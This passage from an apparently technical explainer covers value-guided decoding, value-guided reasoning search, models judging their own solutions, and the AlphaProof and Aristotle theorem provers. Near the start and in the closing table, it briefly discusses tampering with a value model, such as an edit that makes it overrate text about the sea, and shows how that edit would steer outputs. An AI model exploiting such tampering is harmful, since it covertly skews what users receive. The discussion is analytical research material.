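Choosing tokens by value without a search worked badly, much as choosing actions that way did for Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agents. In a chatbot experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89, whereas the full search raised it slightly, to 1.75. The search also raised question-answering scores only slightly, from 58.7% to 59.1%. On a test of toxic language, the search reduced the toxicity of the worst continuations by 34%.

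People who compared the sentiment texts found the desired tone more often in those generated with search, but judged those texts less relevant to the prompt. For negative sentiment, they rated the text generated with search as more relevant in 30% of comparisons and the policy's own text as more relevant in 50%. The classifier rewarded tone and not relevance, so the drop in relevance may result from pursuing the predicted score harder. Search with 50 simulations per token could also take about 100 times as long as generating text without search, though reusing parts of the tree saves some of that time.

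Liu and colleagues add that the search might produce harmful text the policy would not have written by itself, especially if someone tampers with the value model.

### Value models for chains of reasoning

A developer can also train a value model specifically for deployment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* for DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from models of four sizes, cut each solution off at random points, and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, complete it from there. The value model learned from about 2.5 million of these completions to predict the chance that the small model would reach the right answer from a given point.

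The search works in blocks of 4,096 tokens. The language model writes two continuations of every partial solution, and the program keeps the half of these continuations with the highest predicted values. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their predicted values. The table gives average accuracy on four high-school competitions of 30 problems each.

| Model writing the solutions | Solutions per problem | Plain majority vote | Value-guided search |
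|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

The program did worse when it kept blocks at random but still weighted the final vote by value, so the value model helped during the writing as well as in the vote. However, the search brought no such benefit when the program returned the highest-rated solution instead of taking a vote. Overestimates among the top ratings could explain this, because a vote depends less on any single rating.

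The benefit was smallest for the largest model. On one of the four competitions, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the guided 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6%, compared with 67.0% from a plain vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from the completions the value model learned from. Another possible problem is that the value model predicts what the small model would do next. A low value that is accurate for the small model may therefore steer the large model away from reasoning it could have completed.

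### When guidance changes the policy

The same difficulty can arise with only one language model, because the value function describes how the model behaves without guidance, and guiding the model changes its behavior. Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways. After the first opening, it succeeds 60% of the time whatever it writes next. After the second, it succeeds only if it makes one later choice correctly, which it does 30% of the time. An accurate value function assigns 0.6 to the first opening and 0.3 to the second, so a system that picks the higher value takes the first opening. But if the value function also guided the later choice, the system would get that choice right every time, and the second opening would have a value of 1.

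A search that looks past the later choice would discover this. Another remedy is to retrain the value function on guided text, as long as some of that text uses the second opening. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) proposes this, arguing that a value function trained only on the original policy's text misjudges anything outside it. *MAVIS* (2025) is similar. In each round, its value model adjusts the next-token probabilities of a fixed language model, the guided model writes new responses, and the value model trains on them. The predictions gradually come to describe the guided system, although the language model's weights never change.

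### A language model that judges its own work

Methods like GRPO train no critic, so there is none to keep for deployment. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) instead train the language model to evaluate its own solutions. Reinforcement learning already labels every solution as right or wrong, and they use these labels to train the same model to answer "Is this solution correct?" with yes or no. At deployment, the model writes many solutions, and each solution's vote is weighted by the probability the model gives to "yes".

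This evaluator scores only finished solutions, so its target does not depend on which model would continue the text, and the problem with the two openings does not arise. It can still misjudge unfamiliar solutions, but it transferred well in one test. An evaluator trained on the solutions of a reinforcement-trained model, which got 58.6% of problems right at the first attempt, also helped the original model, which got only 34.1% right. Votes weighted by the evaluator's scores beat a plain majority vote by 5%.

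On MATH500, with 512 solutions per problem, the combined model scored 4% higher than one trained without the judging task, and it was up to 32 times more efficient. With GRPO, however, giving more weight to the judging task raised the judge's accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered the share of problems the model solved from about 54% to 35%. Another method without a critic handled both tasks better. Sareen and colleagues also tried using the value function from a PPO run as the judge, but it worked less well than the yes-or-no question.

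The model's evaluation affects the final answer only if someone asks for it and uses the result. In one version, the program lets the model write longer solutions, up to 4,096 tokens, until the weighted vote passes a confidence threshold. The evaluation then controls how much the model writes as well as which answer it returns.

Xu and colleagues guided a search with a language model's "dopamine neurons", using an evaluation that nobody had trained the model to give. To train the probe that reads these neurons, they had the model finish its own partial answers several times and compared its success rate before and after each paragraph.

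During the search, the model writes four candidates for the next step, and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted one-step error δ. All four start from the same text, so they have the same value before the step. If the predictions are accurate, ranking the candidates by δ is the same as ranking them by their value after the step.

Across three models, this search solved 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% for choosing among the four at random and 61.3% for always writing the most probable token. Random choice is the fairer comparison because it also samples its text. The gain over random choice ranged from 2.3 to 8.3 points depending on the model. Each candidate is text the model might have written anyway, but many selections in a row can lead to text it would rarely produce unaided, and the probe has had less training on such text.

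Without the search, the same neurons are still active in the model, but no program uses them to select text. The experiments that set value neurons to zero did not settle whether the model itself does so.

### Theorem provers

In formal mathematics, a program can check the result of a search exactly. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero to proofs in the language Lean. Its moves are tactics, short commands that transform what remains to be proved. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the value head learns to predict minus the number of tactics still needed. If a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, only the longest branch counts. The search turns the predicted value V into a score:

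Q = γ^(−V−1)

With γ = 0.9, for example, a goal that should need two tactics scores 0.90, and one that should need eleven scores 0.35.

AlphaProof uses this score in two opposite ways. It favours a high score when it chooses a tactic, because a high score predicts a short proof. But when it chooses among subgoals that all have to be proved, it favours a low score, because the hardest subgoal is the most likely to make the attempt fail. The value head's prediction for a state is therefore not enough to tell whether the search would head for that state or put it off.

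AlphaProof's search also never commits to a tactic. AlphaZero has to play a move it can't take back, whereas AlphaProof keeps a single tree until it finds a proof or disproof or runs out of time. Its value predictions guide the search, but Lean's checker determines whether it has succeeded. If AlphaProof overrates a state, it can waste simulations and miss a proof, but it cannot get an invalid proof past the checker. KataGo had no such protection when it overrated its ring-shaped groups, because it had to move before the game showed the mistake.

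Because AlphaProof learns from proofs that its own search found, its value head reflects the policy combined with search, not the policy alone. But AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so the value head learns how long a proof will be when one exists and gets no direct training on dead ends. The search reaches dead ends constantly once it moves beyond familiar proofs.

*Aristotle* (2025), by the Harmonic Team, describes a prover whose value function learns from states the search has proved and from nearby states that it disproved or could not prove after considerable effort. One large language model serves as both policy and value function, with almost the same prompt for each, and a single marker in the prompt selects the output. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle looks for the most promising tactic and then turns to the hardest state that results from it.

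AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Aristotle solved five of the six problems in 2025. On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with an average of two minutes per problem on one Google AI chip, and 43.7% with an average of 12 hours. These scores are for the complete systems, so they don't measure how much the value functions contributed.

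Both provers continue training while they work on the hardest problems. AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem and learns from the ones it can solve, which raised its score on the past Olympiad problems to 58.3%. Aristotle retrains on the records of its failed attempts. This training exposes the networks to the unusual states that a particular problem leads to. It also leaves no clear point at which training ends and deployment begins.

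### The same weights in different systems

Suppose a researcher takes a policy and value model trained with PPO and edits the value model to greatly overrate any text about the sea, a subject the policy seldom mentions. The effect depends on how the system runs.

| How the system runs | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|
| The policy writes alone | None |
| The policy writes 50 texts and the value model picks one | Picks a text about the sea if the 50 include one |
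| A search consults the value model before every token | Steers towards the sea from the start, if the policy's likely tokens allow it |
| The policy trains on the search's texts, then writes alone | Writes about the sea with no value model running |

The first three systems have identical weights. The first doesn't use the value model's predictions, the second uses them to choose among finished texts, and the third uses them to guide the choice of every token. In the fourth, the policy's own weights carry the value model's influence, much as they did when MuZero played well without its search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes search in language models as both a way to improve the current answer and a source of training data.

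Whether a value function is part of the action criterion depends on whether the deployed program calls it and how the program uses its output. The training algorithm alone doesn't determine this. PPO produces a critic that may never run again after training, while a model trained with GRPO can get an evaluator during training, as Sareen and colleagues showed, or long afterwards.

For some systems, public information shows whether the critic is kept at deployment. By September 2025, Harmonic was taking registrations for early access to Aristotle, whose published design uses a value function during the search. The language-model experiments described here don't show whether commercial general-purpose assistants and coding agents use a critic, because they test research set-ups. Knowing how a developer trained a model doesn't settle it either. For example, Hou and colleagues trained GLM-5.2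 with a critic, but the model could be deployed with or without it. To find out, an outsider would need a description of the program that runs the agent, or enough access to change the value predictions and see whether the agent acts differently.
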